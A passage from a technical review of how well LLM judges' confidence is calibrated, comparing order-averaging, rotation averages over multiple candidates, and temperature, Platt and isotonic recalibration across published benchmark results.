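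For Qwen2.5-7B on RewardBench, this gives a flip rate of about 28%, and the averaged verdict was right on about 68% of the flips. Because the single order was random, the flip rate could easily be off by two or three points. A judge with a mean confidence of 0.967 must be very confident on most of its flips, and two confident but opposite verdicts average to little more than 0.5. Even if the judge had been certain on every stable pair, its mean confidence on flips after averaging could not have exceeded 0.62. Averaging therefore seems to have left it underconfident on flips by at least 6 points, while it stayed overconfident on stable pairs. ECE counts both errors, so mean confidence probably fell by more than 0.056.

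Averaging also improved the ranking of verdicts. AUROC rose in all twelve rows, by between 0.001 (Llama on Chatbot Arena) and 0.073 (Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench).

Badshah and colleagues repeated the comparison with the two smaller Qwen models on JudgeBench and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences. ECE fell in all four cases. For Qwen2.5-7B on JudgeBench, it fell from 0.335 to 0.174 even though accuracy dropped from 59.6% to 58.2%, so lower confidence must explain the whole improvement.

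Skywork-Critic, an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for comparing answers, was the best-calibrated judge before averaging. On RewardBench, averaging lowered its ECE from 0.059 to 0.039 and raised its accuracy from 88.5% to 90.4%, a gain almost exactly as large as the fall in ECE. Its AUROC dropped from 0.816 to 0.795, so its confidence became slightly worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

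### Why written confidence scored well

The averaged probability has a lower ECE than one-order token probabilities in all twelve rows, but a lower ECE than written confidence in only five. Badshah and colleagues write that averaging had lower ECE than these two methods in most configurations, which is true only if the two comparisons are pooled.

Yet written confidence did not help identify which verdicts were correct. Its AUROC was between 0.450 and 0.502 in every row, no better than chance. For example, Qwen2.5-14B was right on 85% of RewardBench pairs, and its written confidence had an ECE of 0.090 and an AUROC of 0.502. If a user kept only the most confident half of its verdicts, roughly 15% of them would still be wrong. With averaged probabilities, the AUROC was 0.809, and keeping the most confident half would remove most of the errors. The written numbers had a low ECE only because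 they were usually near the judge's overall accuracy.

The rating scale is another problem. It ran from 0 for a guess to 1 for certainty, like the scale for the human ratings that Carro and colleagues collected, so a rating of 0.8 would mean a probability of 0.9. Converting the ratings to probabilities would leave AUROC unchanged but increase the ECE of any judge whose ratings were already too high.

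Skywork-Critic's written ratings probably contain no information. Their ECE was 0.271, 0.384 and 0.259 on the three benchmarks, where accuracy was 0.771, 0.885 and 0.759. A constant rating of 0.5 would produce these ECE values, and AUROC was exactly 0.500 each time. The software may have filled in 0.5 whenever the critic failed to return a number.

### Averaging compared with voting

Averaging the probabilities gave a lower ECE than voting over the two orders in all twelve rows, by 0.008 to 0.050, and also in the seven further comparisons on other benchmarks and with Skywork-Critic. Both methods choose the same answer in these experiments, so they differ only in confidence. Voting did worse because these judges made many mistakes on stable pairs.

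Badshah and colleagues also compared averaging over both orders with Jung and colleagues' method, which uses agreement among five simulated annotators. Averaging had a lower ECE in five of six cases and a higher AUROC in all six, and it used two readings per pair instead of five.

A comparison with five randomly sampled verdicts is harder to interpret. Taking the majority verdict raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MT-Bench to 84.3%, compared with 73.8% for averaging over the two orders. If the samples had come from the same token probabilities, the majority would nearly always have been the more probable letter, and accuracy would have stayed near the 73.1% measured with one order. The sampled runs must have differed in some other way, perhaps by including written reasoning, so voting may not be the cause of their poor calibration.

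Wang and colleagues measured how much information voting discards. Their voting method counts a flip as a tie and gives it half credit, so its accuracy equals the mean accuracy of the two orders. Averaging the probabilities first therefore changes accuracy by $f(a-\frac12)$, where $a$ is again the fraction of flips on which the more confident order is right.

| Judge | Written reasoning | RewardBench, voting → averaging | MT-Bench, voting → averaging |
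|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 88.4% → 88.6% | 86.3% → 87.3% |
| GPT-4o | No | 89.7% → 90.5% | 85.6% → 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 68.9% → 74.2% | 76.2% → 80.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 58.9% → 68.6% | 63.0% → 76.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 56.3% → 63.9% | 51.5% → 73.5% |
| Mistral-7B | No | 53.8% → 59.1% | 51.5% → 65.5% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | Yes | 59.6% → 69.7% | 51.5% → 75.4% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | No | 48.2% → 48.8% | 43.0% → 33.4% |

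The small judges gained most from averaging. With reasoning, Mistral and Prometheus changed their verdicts when the order was swapped on so many MT-Bench pairs that voting was barely better than guessing, but the relative strength of their two preferences still identified the better answer on about three-quarters of pairs. GPT-4o had much less to gain. But averaging lowered Prometheus's accuracy on MT-Bench by almost 10 points when it judged without reasoning, because the verdict it was more confident in was usually wrong.

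Averaging over both orders improves calibration only if the user keeps the averaged probability. Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B choose between "first is better", "tie" and "second is better", with written reasoning. Combining the distributions from the two orders before picking a winner raised RewardBench accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%, but it also raised the squared error from 0.240 to 0.265. Always answering 50% would have given a lower error, 0.25, because the method assigned all the probability to one answer even when the two orders conflicted. Keeping the mean of the distributions gave the same accuracy and a squared error of 0.207 to 0.222, depending on when the researchers combined the orders.

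### Reversing 1,850 pairs for eighteen judges

The judges in those experiments are now old. Li and colleagues showed all 1,850 of their RewardBench and JudgeBench pairs in both orders to JEV, fourteen other language models, PairRM (an older reward model) and two versions of Laya. Every judge first read the pairs in the same random order, the *base order*, and the one-order figures come from that reading. The table gives results for eleven of the judges. Its Brier scores are again double the usual two-answer score.

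| Judge | Flips, RewardBench | Flips, JudgeBench | Flips at 0.9+ | Brier score, one order → averaged | AUROC, one order → averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0 of 23 | 0.111 → 0.109 | 0.896 → 0.894 |
| JEV | 3.7% | 11.1% | 3 of 95 | 0.148 → 0.141 | 0.863 → 0.858 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 3.1% | 7 of 45 | 0.112 → 0.103 | 0.873 → 0.888 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5% | 6.6% | 10 of 76 | 0.126 → 0.116 | 0.859 → 0.880 |
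| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.1% | 9.7% | 18 of 111 | 0.141 → 0.129 | 0.840 → 0.881 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.7% | 28.3% | 28 of 230 | 0.262 → 0.228 | 0.631 → 0.775 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.7% | 26.3% | 80 of 208 | 0.210 → 0.180 | 0.715 → 0.807 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 5.2% | 26.3% | 48 of 140 | 0.158 → 0.136 | 0.776 → 0.875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.3% | 12.9% | 40 of 77 | 0.114 → 0.100 | 0.817 → 0.905 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5% | 24.6% | 98 of 152 | 0.176 → 0.139 | 0.770 → 0.864 |
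| Qwen3.5 27B | 8.3% | 17.7% | 131 of 187 | 0.209 → 0.173 | 0.692 → 0.833 |

The flip rates count a pair with an invalid output as a flip, while the other columns exclude such pairs. "Flips at 0.9+" uses the judge's confidence when it saw the pair in the base order.

Averaging over the two orders lowered the Brier score for all eighteen judges. The algebra makes this likely, but guarantees a fall only relative to the mean of the two orders' scores. A lower Brier score can also mean little. One version of Laya flipped its verdict on more than half of RewardBench pairs and nearly four-fifths of JudgeBench pairs, and was right less than half the time. Its Brier score still fell from 0.617 to 0.557, while its AUROC stayed at about 0.5.

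AUROC is more informative because averaging is not mathematically guaranteed to raise it. When a verdict flips, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so a good confidence ranking would put flips near the bottom. Averaging moves them there by pulling their confidence towards 0.5. How much this helps depends on how high their confidence was before averaging. JEV's flips already had low confidence. It flipped on 46% of pairs with a confidence below 0.6, but on only 3 of the 1,293 pairs at 0.9 or above. Averaging therefore had almost nothing to correct, and JEV's AUROC fell by 0.005. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 made more than half of their flips at 0.9 or above, and their AUROC rose by 0.088 and 0.141 respectively.

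A fixed cutoff of 0.9 misses part of this effect. GPT-4.1 mini had the largest gain in AUROC, 0.144, although only 12% of its flips were at a confidence of 0.9 or above. It reported confidence that high on only a third of pairs, and its one-order AUROC of 0.631 suggests that its confidence was only weakly related to whether its verdicts were right. Flips can therefore harm the ranking even when a judge rarely reports high confidence.

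The overall rate at which a judge picks the first answer is a poor guide to how often its verdict flips when the order is reversed. GPT-OSS 120B chose the first position in 48% of its JudgeBench readings, but its verdict flipped on 84 pairs. It picked whichever answer came first on 36 of them and whichever came second on 48. Other judges clearly favored one position. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3 Flash picked the second position both times on 77 pairs and the first on 9, while Qwen3.5 picked the second both times on 8 pairs and the first on 54.

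JEV also judged 4,500 pairs from RM-Bench, which varies the style of the answers, in both orders. It flipped on 8.5% of them, but only 16 of the 381 flips were at 0.9 or above. Where the wrong answer was more elaborately written, averaging reduced the error rate among verdicts at 0.9 or above from 10.0% to 7.9%. The share of verdicts above that threshold fell from 51% to 48%. AUROC on these pairs rose from 0.750 to 0.764, so the small drop on the other benchmarks is not a general pattern for JEV.

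### Which order is right when they disagree

Averaging over both orders raised JEV's accuracy from 89.89% to 90.65%, a gain of 0.76 points (95% interval 0.00 to 1.57). After correcting for testing eighteen judges, Li and colleagues found only one significant gain, 6.1 points for Gemini 3 Flash on 270 JudgeBench pairs. They also found a significant loss for Qwen3.6, which occurred because averaging needs a valid reading in both orders and some of its outputs were invalid.

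Averaging the two orders raises accuracy by $f(a-\frac12)$ over their mean accuracy, where $f$ is the share of pairs whose verdict flips and $a$ is how often the more confident order is right on those pairs. JEV flipped on 95 of 1,850 pairs, so $f$ is 0.051, and a gain of 0.0076 would imply that $a$ is about 65%. But the published gain is over the base order alone, not over the mean of the two orders.

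The published accuracies allow an exact count instead. JEV was right in both orders on 1,621 pairs, right in the base order on 1,663 and right after averaging on 1,677. Of the 95 flips, the base order was therefore right on 42, the reversed order on the other 53, and the averaged verdict on 56, or 59%. The standard error with so few flips is about 5 points, so 59% is not clearly better than chance.

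Leaving aside PairRM and Laya, nine judges had an invalid output on at most one pair, and the same calculation works for them. Most counts could be off by one or two because the published percentages are rounded.

| Judge | Flips | Base order right | Reversed order right | Averaged verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 95 | 42 | 53 | 56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 | 33 | 43 | 45 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 230 | 110 | 120 | 121 |
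| Qwen3.5 27B | 187 | 90 | 97 | 94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 152 | 56 | 96 | 71 |
| All nine judges | 1,325 | 615 | 710 | 695 |

Across the nine judges, the more confident verdict was right on about 52% of flips, the pairs where swapping the order changed the verdict. The gains in accuracy were small because, on these pairs, the strength of the two preferences contains almost no information about which is correct. This was mostly not the case for the small models that Wang and colleagues tested. A judge with a strong, uniform preference for one position flips on many easy pairs, where its assessment of the content is still a good guide to the correct verdict. Judges with less position bias flip mainly on pairs that are hard for them.

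The base order also happened to be the worse one on flips for most of these judges, which inflates the published gains. Gemini 3 Flash is the extreme case: on JudgeBench, its base order was right on 27 of 86 flips and its reversed order on the other 59. Using only the reversed order would have raised its accuracy by 9 points. Averaging slightly lowered its accuracy compared with the mean accuracy of the two orders on all 1,850 pairs, so the one significant gain reflects the choice of base order more than the effect of averaging.

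Averaging can still improve calibration. If $a$ is close to one half, the confidence on a flip should be close to 0.5, and averaging moves it toward that value. Gemini 3 Flash had a JudgeBench ECE of 0.14 and an accuracy of 76% in the base order, so its mean confidence was at most 0.90. On the 264 pairs where it gave the same verdict in both orders, it was right 90.5% of the time. Unless its confidence differed greatly between flips and stable pairs, nearly all its overconfidence came from flips, and averaging should have removed most of it. Li and colleagues do not report the ECE after averaging, which is needed to confirm this.

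### Whether a calibrated judge becomes underconfident

Neither set of experiments directly tests whether averaging makes a well-calibrated judge underconfident, which is the main worry from the theory. The judges that Badshah and colleagues used were already overconfident, so lowering their confidence was bound to help. Li and colleagues tested judges that were well calibrated on a single order, but for the averaged pairs they report accuracy, Brier score and AUROC, not ECE.

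Their other figures still limit how large the effect could be. Averaging lowers mean confidence only on pairs where the verdict flips. GPT-6 Astra flipped on 23 pairs, all with a confidence below 0.9, so its mean confidence can have fallen by at most 0.005. Its accuracy rose by 0.2 points. The two changes together could shift the overall gap by less than one percentage point, which is too little to matter in practice. For JEV, the limit is about three points.

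JEV on JudgeBench is the better test, because it was well calibrated there in one order (with an ECE of 0.03) and still flipped on 11% of pairs. In their analysis of averaged verdicts, Li and colleagues report a mean confidence of 0.80 for JEV, whose averaged accuracy was 81.0%. Any overall underconfidence was therefore about one percentage point, which is less than the accuracy's standard error of two points. Overconfidence on some pairs could still be cancelling out underconfidence on others.

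Some of the RM-Bench results approximate the high-confidence end of a reliability diagram for JEV's averaged probabilities. A pair whose verdict flips with presentation order cannot have an averaged confidence above 0.75, so all the verdicts in this range are on stable pairs, where the theory predicts underconfidence.

| Averaged confidence | Answers in the same style: errors | Accuracy | Wrong answer more elaborate: errors | Accuracy |
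|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 7 of 136 | 94.9% | 26 of 151 | 82.8% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 13 of 249 | 94.8% | 26 of 215 | 87.9% |
| 0.99 and above | 5 of 454 | 98.9% | 5 of 354 | 98.6% |

When the two answers had the same style, accuracy was close to confidence in all three rows, with no sign of general underconfidence. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, JEV was overconfident by roughly 10 points at confidences between 0.90 and 0.99. Averaging over the two orders cannot remove this error because both contain the same misleading style. Each prompt contributes three pairs to each half of the table, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the counts suggest.

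*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) does report ECE after combining the orders, but with an extra step. It averages the difference between a judge's scores for two answers over both orders, then converts the average to a probability with a slope specific to each judge. Averaging score differences resembles averaging log-odds. Measured against human choices, excluding ties, seven of eight judges had an ECE between 0.027 and 0.058. The eighth, Qwen3.5-27B, had an ECE of 0.10, and its accuracy was about 10 points below its confidence in every bin. On a second collection of comparisons, ComparIA, two Qwen judges had an ECE of 0.080 and 0.101.

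Order-averaged scores can therefore support fairly good calibration, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because a steeper slope would have compensated if averaging had made the differences too small. To isolate the effect, researchers would need a judge that is calibrated in each order and flips on perhaps 10% of pairs or more. They could then compare the ECE of its raw probabilities before and after averaging. Li and colleagues describe a package of saved outputs for reproducing their main analyses, and the readings of 1,850 pairs in both orders would be enough to run that comparison for several current judges.

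## Averaging over orders with three or more candidates

Two answers have only two orders, so a judge can read both. With $K$ candidates there are $K!$ orders, which is 6 for three candidates, 24 for four and more than $10^{18}$ for twenty. In most studies, the judge therefore reads only the $K$ *rotations* of one starting order, made by repeatedly moving the first candidate to the end of the list. Each candidate appears once in every position, and the researchers average its $K$ probabilities. The judge's confidence is the highest of these averages, which can be as low as $1/K$. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) used a similar design for four-option test questions, with four readings per question instead of 24.

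### What rotations leave out

The gap appears with as few as three candidates. Their six orders form two *cyclic classes*, and rotating an order keeps it in the same class.

| Class | Orders |
|---|---|
| Rotations of ABC | ABC, BCA, CAB |
| Rotations of ACB | ACB, CBA, BAC |

Both classes put each candidate in each position once, but they differ in which candidate follows which. B comes directly after A in two of the rotations of ABC and in none of the rotations of ACB. With $K$ candidates there are $(K-1)!$ classes, so four candidates have six, and a rotation average uses only one of them.

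The order of the lower-scoring options also affects the answer. Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, gave Qwen3-8B questions with 20 options and first had it score each option alone. They then shuffled the options but kept the three top-scoring ones in the same positions, with the same letters. Shuffling the other 17 changed 15% of the answers, compared with 18% when all 20 were shuffled.

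A rotation average can therefore still depend on the starting order. Across two models and two tasks, Huang and colleagues found that a shuffle changed 0.3% of rotation-averaged answers with two options, 2.5% with four, 3.8% with eight and 8.0% with 20. The 0.3% is probably numerical noise, because shuffling two options leaves the same two orders in the average. For the same reason, a test that uses only rotations understates instability. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) points out that the share of questions that flip over $K$ rotations is a lower bound on the share that flip over all $K!$ orders.

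Sorting the candidates alphabetically before rotating them would make the average independent of their order in the original prompt. This would eliminate flips, but the average would still come from one class of orders, and another sorting rule could give a different answer.

### When a rotation average cancels position bias

Averaging the probabilities over all $K$ rotations of an order removes position bias completely if each position adds a fixed amount to the probability of whatever is shown there, as *BayesBench* (2026) assumes. These amounts sum to zero because the probabilities always sum to 1, so they cancel in the average.

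Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, make the corresponding assumption about logits:

$$\text{logit of candidate } i \text{ at position } j = c_i + b_j.$$

Here the average has to be over log probabilities. Each candidate's sum then includes every $b_j$ once, so the bias cancels, as it did in the average of log-odds over two orders.

With two answers, any pair of readings fits the logit assumption for some content preference and some bias. With three, the data can contradict the assumption, because three rotations give six independent log-odds and the assumption has only four free parameters. Reversing a list of three or more options moves it to another class. If the assumption holds, this should not change the averaged logarithms. Results from Zhang and colleagues contradict the assumption. They tested eleven open models on two tasks with 20 options, and reversal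 still changed 14% and 18% of the averaged answers, down from 33% for a single reading on both tasks.

### JEV with four candidates

Li and colleagues ran the only experiment here that applies rotations to a judge and reports calibration. They took 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one preferred and three rejected responses, had JEV choose the best response in four rotations, and averaged the probabilities.

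| Measure | One rotation (400 judgments) | Four averaged (100 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| AUROC | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| ECE, ten bins | 0.046 | 0.106 |
| Brier score (all labels) | 0.376 | 0.371 |
| Log score | 0.709 | 0.690 |

The small improvements in the last two rows were mathematically guaranteed, as they were with two orders. The fall in accuracy is a difference of two prompts, with a 95% interval from −4 points to 0. Accuracy in the separate rotations ranged from 69% to 74%.

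The rise in AUROC is plausible. JEV chose the same response in all four rotations on 87 prompts, and the other 13 all had an averaged confidence below 0.56, near the bottom of the ranking. But with only 30 errors, an AUROC of 0.854 has a standard error of about 0.04.

The increase in ECE looks like the underconfidence that theory predicts when a calibrated judge's probabilities are averaged. However, the two ECE values come from samples of different sizes, and ECE is biased upwards in small samples.

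The published figures allow a rough estimate of that bias. In the original order, JEV's confidence was below 0.5 on 20 prompts, from 0.5 to 0.7 on 20, from 0.7 to 0.9 on 31, and 0.9 or higher on 29. A perfectly calibrated judge with these confidences would have an average ECE of about 0.08 on 100 judgments, using equal-width bins, and its ECE would exceed 0.106 in roughly one sample in six. On 400 independent judgments, its average ECE would be about 0.04. Both of JEV's scores are therefore close to what perfect calibration would produce.

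The 400 judgments are not independent, though, because the four judgments of a prompt have the same correct answer and usually the same verdict. If all four always fell in the same bin, the noise floor would stay at 0.08. JEV's confidence varied by 0.10 across rotations on average, about the width of a bin, so the noise floor for the 400 judgments is between 0.04 and 0.08. Sample size could explain up to two-thirds of the increase on average, and chance could explain the rest.

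The direction of the error also gives little support to the theory. As with two orders, averaging lowers mean confidence only through readings that differ from the averaged verdict. The agreement rate between rotations implies that there were only about 17 such readings out of 400, all with confidence below 0.6, so averaging can have lowered mean confidence by no more than about 0.03. JEV's mean confidence was 0.73 in the original order, so its mean confidence after averaging was between about 0.70 and 0.73. Its accuracy was 70%, so JEV was not underconfident overall after averaging. Most of the 0.106 error must come from bins with errors in opposite directions, a pattern that noise also produces.

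### A matched comparison

A fair test would use the same 100 prompts on both sides:

1. Calculate ECE separately for each rotation, with the same bins, and average the four values.
2. Calculate ECE for the averaged probabilities.
3. Bootstrap the difference over prompts, keeping each prompt's four readings together.
4. Simulate a noise floor for each rotation and for the average.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) uses the same kind of paired bootstrap to compare the ECE of two ways of splitting answer letters into tokens.

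If the bins have fixed edges, step 1 can't lower the baseline, because pooling four rotations lets opposite errors cancel within each bin. The average one-rotation ECE on 100 prompts is therefore at least 0.046 and probably well above it. The 400 saved readings would be enough to run the whole comparison, although 100 prompts could reveal only a fairly large difference.

### Averaging logarithms over one class

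Zhang and colleagues use larger samples, but they test general choice tasks such as sorting bank customers' requests. Their method, AnyJev, reads the probabilities of the option letters from an ordinary open model and averages their logarithms over all rotations. It can also divide out the model's average preference for each position, which they call the label prior.

Rotations alone changed calibration very little. On 213 questions from JevBench, a benchmark of short decisions, ECE fell for six of eight models and rose for two, by 0.010 to 0.016 in every case. In a separate test on 46,320 decisions, ECE fell from 0.070 to 0.049 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.198 to 0.191 for Qwen3-32B. These models were mostly overconfident, and most of the error remained because averaging logarithms lowers confidence much less than averaging probabilities does when the readings are extreme.

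### IJev: averaging over several classes

IJev extends AnyJev to more than one cyclic class. As Zhang (2026), in *IJev*, describes it, the procedure has five steps:

1. Ask the model about each option alone, and sort the options by how strongly it answers "yes". This starting order doesn't depend on the order in the original question.
2. Read all $K$ rotations of the current order.
3. Divide out the position preferences and average the logarithms over the rotations, as AnyJev does.
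4. Sort the options by the resulting probabilities and return to step 2 with the new order.
5. After 20 rounds, average the probabilities from all the rounds.

Suppose there are three options, the starting order is ABC, and the first round ranks B above A above C. The new order, BAC, is not a rotation of ABC, so it belongs to the other class and two rounds cover all six orders. If the first round had ranked B above C above A, the new order would have been BCA, which is a rotation of ABC, and the second round would have added no new orders. With 20 options, even 20 rounds cover only a tiny fraction of the classes.

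Zhang tested five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks and computed ECE with 15 equal-mass bins. IJev had a lower ECE than AnyJev's single rotation average in all 25 combinations of model and benchmark. The reductions ranged from about 0.01 to 0.20. The largest was for Mistral-7B on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, where ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.28. The results for Qwen3-8B were as follows.

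| Benchmark | Options | One order | Rotation average | IJev, rounds averaged as logarithms | IJev, rounds averaged as probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking20 | 20 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Newsgroups | 20 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3–10 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Typed Decisions | 4–5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| JevBench | 3–6 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

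The last two columns use the same readings and differ only in how they combine the rounds. As with two orders, a single very confident reading has much more influence on the average of the logarithms.

The Banking20 results, from 799 questions, show how this affects confidence. The last column adds ECE to accuracy, which again assumes overconfidence in every bin.

| Model | Rounds | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence |
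|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | One | 69.5% | 0.262 | 0.957 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20, logarithms | 70.5% | 0.254 | 0.959 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20, probabilities | 70.3% | 0.190 | 0.893 |
| Qwen3-4B | One | 76.0% | 0.223 | 0.983 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20, logarithms | 77.2% | 0.203 | 0.975 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20, probabilities | 77.1% | 0.156 | 0.927 |
| Qwen3-8B | One | 80.4% | 0.181 | 0.985 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20, logarithms | 81.9% | 0.166 | 0.985 |
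| Qwen3-8B | 20, probabilities | 81.7% | 0.135 | 0.952 |

Both ways of averaging raise accuracy by about one point. Averaging the log probabilities leaves confidence almost unchanged, so ECE falls only about as much as accuracy rises. Averaging the probabilities lowers confidence by 0.03 to 0.06, which accounts for most of its advantage in ECE.

This is what the theory predicts for models that start out badly overconfident. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) reports a similar pattern on multiple-choice mathematics questions, where ECE fell steadily as the number of averaged orders rose from one to eight, while accuracy stayed near 43%. The result shouldn't carry over to a judge that is already calibrated. IJev's benchmarks also involve classifying a request or answering a question, and none involves judging candidate answers.

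### Cost

IJev needs $K$ questions about single options and $K$ readings per round. With 20 options and 20 rounds, that is 420 model calls, compared with 20 for one rotation average and one for a single reading. On one graphics card, Qwen3-8B took 12 seconds per Banking20 decision with IJev and 0.6 seconds with AnyJev. Stopping after two rounds takes only 60 calls and, for the three Qwen models, gave between 66% and 79% of the reduction in ECE achieved by going from one round to 20.

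Judges usually compare far fewer than 20 candidates, and reading every order can then take fewer calls than IJev. Four candidates have 24 orders, which take 24 calls, while 20 full rounds of IJev would take 84. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the 400 calls to JEV cost four cents in total, so reading all 24 orders of the same 100 prompts would have cost about 24 cents and covered every cyclic class.

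## Recalibrating a judge with labelled verdicts

The Qwen2.5 and Llama judges were still overconfident after order-averaging. An analyst can correct this without changing the judges by using a sample of labelled verdicts to fit a function that maps each judge's probabilities to better-calibrated ones.

### Temperature, Platt and isotonic corrections

*Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds of a probability $p$ by a single number $T$:

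$$p' = \sigma\!\left(\frac1T\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

A temperature above 1 moves probabilities towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them away from it. Setting $T=2$ replaces the odds with their square root, so odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1 and a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75. Suppose an overconfident judge has given 90 labelled verdicts.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence after $T=2$ |
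|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 60 | 45 | 75% | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 20 | 66.7% | 0.667 |

The usual fitting method is to choose the $T$ with the lowest average log score on the labelled verdicts. Here the best $T$ is exactly 2, which lowers the log score from 0.665 to 0.587 and ECE from 0.144 to 0. Real data never fit this neatly. The correction changes neither the verdicts nor their ranking by confidence, so accuracy and AUROC stay the same.

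*Platt scaling* has two parameters, a slope $a$ and an intercept $c$:

$$p' = \sigma\!\left(a\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+c\right).$$

With $c=0$, this is temperature scaling with $T=1/a$. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) applies Platt scaling and then *beta calibration* to the combined votes of panels of judges. Beta calibration gives $\ln p$ and $\ln(1-p)$ separate slopes, so it can correct near-certainty about one answer differently from near-certainty about the other.

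*Isotonic regression* fits a non-decreasing step function, which can also replace the bins of a reliability diagram. It assumes no formula, so it overfits easily. On Laya, Khan and Misri found that isotonic regression had an average ECE of 0.000 on the data used to fit it and 0.108 on held-out data, while temperature scaling had 0.074 and 0.073.

None of these methods adds much information about which verdicts are right. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) tested 17 corrections on judges that rate single answers. The median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction.

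### Correcting a position preference

A strictly rising correction $f$ keeps every verdict if it treats the two answers alike, meaning that

$$f(1-p) = 1-f(p).$$

Setting $p=0.5$ gives $f(0.5)=0.5$, so any answer with more than half the probability keeps more than half. Temperature scaling always has this symmetry, but Platt scaling has it only when the intercept is zero.

An intercept can therefore change verdicts, which is useful when the judge favours a position. Suppose the earlier judge, which has a content preference of 1 for A and a bias of 2 towards the first slot, compares pairs where A is correct 73.1% of the time. If $p$ is the judge's probability for the first answer, a slope of 1 and an intercept of −2 cancel the bias.

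| Shown first | Probability of first answer | After correction | How often it is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.953 | 0.731 | 73.1% |
| B | 0.731 | 0.269 | 26.9% |

The corrected judge picks A in either order, is right 73.1% of the time and is perfectly calibrated, although it evaluates each pair only once. Temperature scaling would have left its accuracy at 50%.

This works only if the analyst fits the correction to the probability of the *first* answer. A correction fitted to confidence adjusts a verdict with 0.8 confidence the same way whether the judge chose the first answer or the second.

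A fixed intercept also removes only the bias that all pairs share. If the bias is 3 on half the pairs and 1 on the rest, subtracting 2 leaves an error of 1 in the log-odds on every pair. Averaging the log-odds over both presentation orders avoids this error but requires the judge to read each pair twice.

### Fitting after averaging

Averaging over presentation order changes a judge's calibration, so a correction that works for the single-order probabilities may not work for the averaged ones. Two of the earlier examples show errors in opposite directions.

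The judge with independent errors is calibrated at 0.8 in each order, so its fitted temperature is 1. Keeping that temperature after averaging leaves its stable pairs at 0.8, although its verdicts on them are right 94.1% of the time. Fitting the temperature after averaging gives 0.5 and removes this calibration error.

The second is the position-biased judge from the table above. Its single-order probabilities are much too confident, and the best temperature for them is about 5.3. Averaging over the two orders lowers the probability of A to 0.611, below its true value of 0.731. Dividing the log-odds by 5.3 would then lower it further, to 0.52. A temperature fitted after averaging would be 0.45, which would restore the probability to 0.731.

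The analyst should therefore combine the two orders first and fit the correction to the result. All readings of a pair share a label, so they should all go in either the fitting set or the test set. The correction should also be symmetric. Once the orders are combined, neither answer has a position, and an intercept would make the result depend on which answer the analyst called A. For isotonic regression, the analyst can force this symmetry by entering every pair twice, once as $(\bar p, Y)$ and once as $(1-\bar p, 1-Y)$, though this adds no information.

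*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* follows this sequence, averaging each judge's score differences and then fitting a slope for that judge. No published study seems to have compared fitting before averaging with fitting after averaging on the same pairs, so the recommendation is based on the algebra.

### How well fitted temperatures transfer

For each of three tasks, Li and colleagues fitted a temperature to JEV's verdicts, apparently using one presentation order per pair, and tested it on new verdicts from the same task.

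| Task | Verdicts used to fit | Temperature | 0.9 becomes | Held-out log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 64 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.192 → 0.216 |
| JudgeBench | 32 | 2.15 | 0.74 | 0.449 → 0.475 |
| HaluEval | 32 | 4.45 | 0.62 | 0.496 → 0.304 |

The correction helped on HaluEval but hurt on the other two tasks, where JEV was already well calibrated. Samples this small can easily produce a temperature far from 1 by chance. If a perfectly calibrated judge gives 32 verdicts at 0.9, it makes 3.2 errors on average. The best temperature is 0.64 with one error and 1.50 with six. About a quarter of samples would have at most one error or at least six.

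The fitted temperature of 4.45 improved the log score on HaluEval, but it turns 0.99 into 0.74, while JEV's verdicts there at 0.9 and above were right 93% of the time. The score may have improved mainly because it penalizes near-certain errors so heavily. With the floor that Li and colleagues put on probabilities, the penalty for such an error can reach 13.8, compared with 2.3 for an error at 0.9. Many of JEV's apparent errors on HaluEval were faults in the labels, so the fitted temperature may partly correct for bad labels.

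Laya shows a different problem. Khan and Misri first fitted a single temperature, 2.43, to all 1,065 questions. This raised the overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173, because the groups of questions needed opposite corrections. They then fitted a separate temperature to each group and tested each one on questions left out of its fit.

| Question type | Questions | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
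|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three to five options | 681 | 0.75 | 0.054 | 0.051 |
| Eleven or more options | 270 | 4.20 | 0.225 | 0.059 |
| Ratings | 89 | 1.03 | 0.137 | 0.116 |
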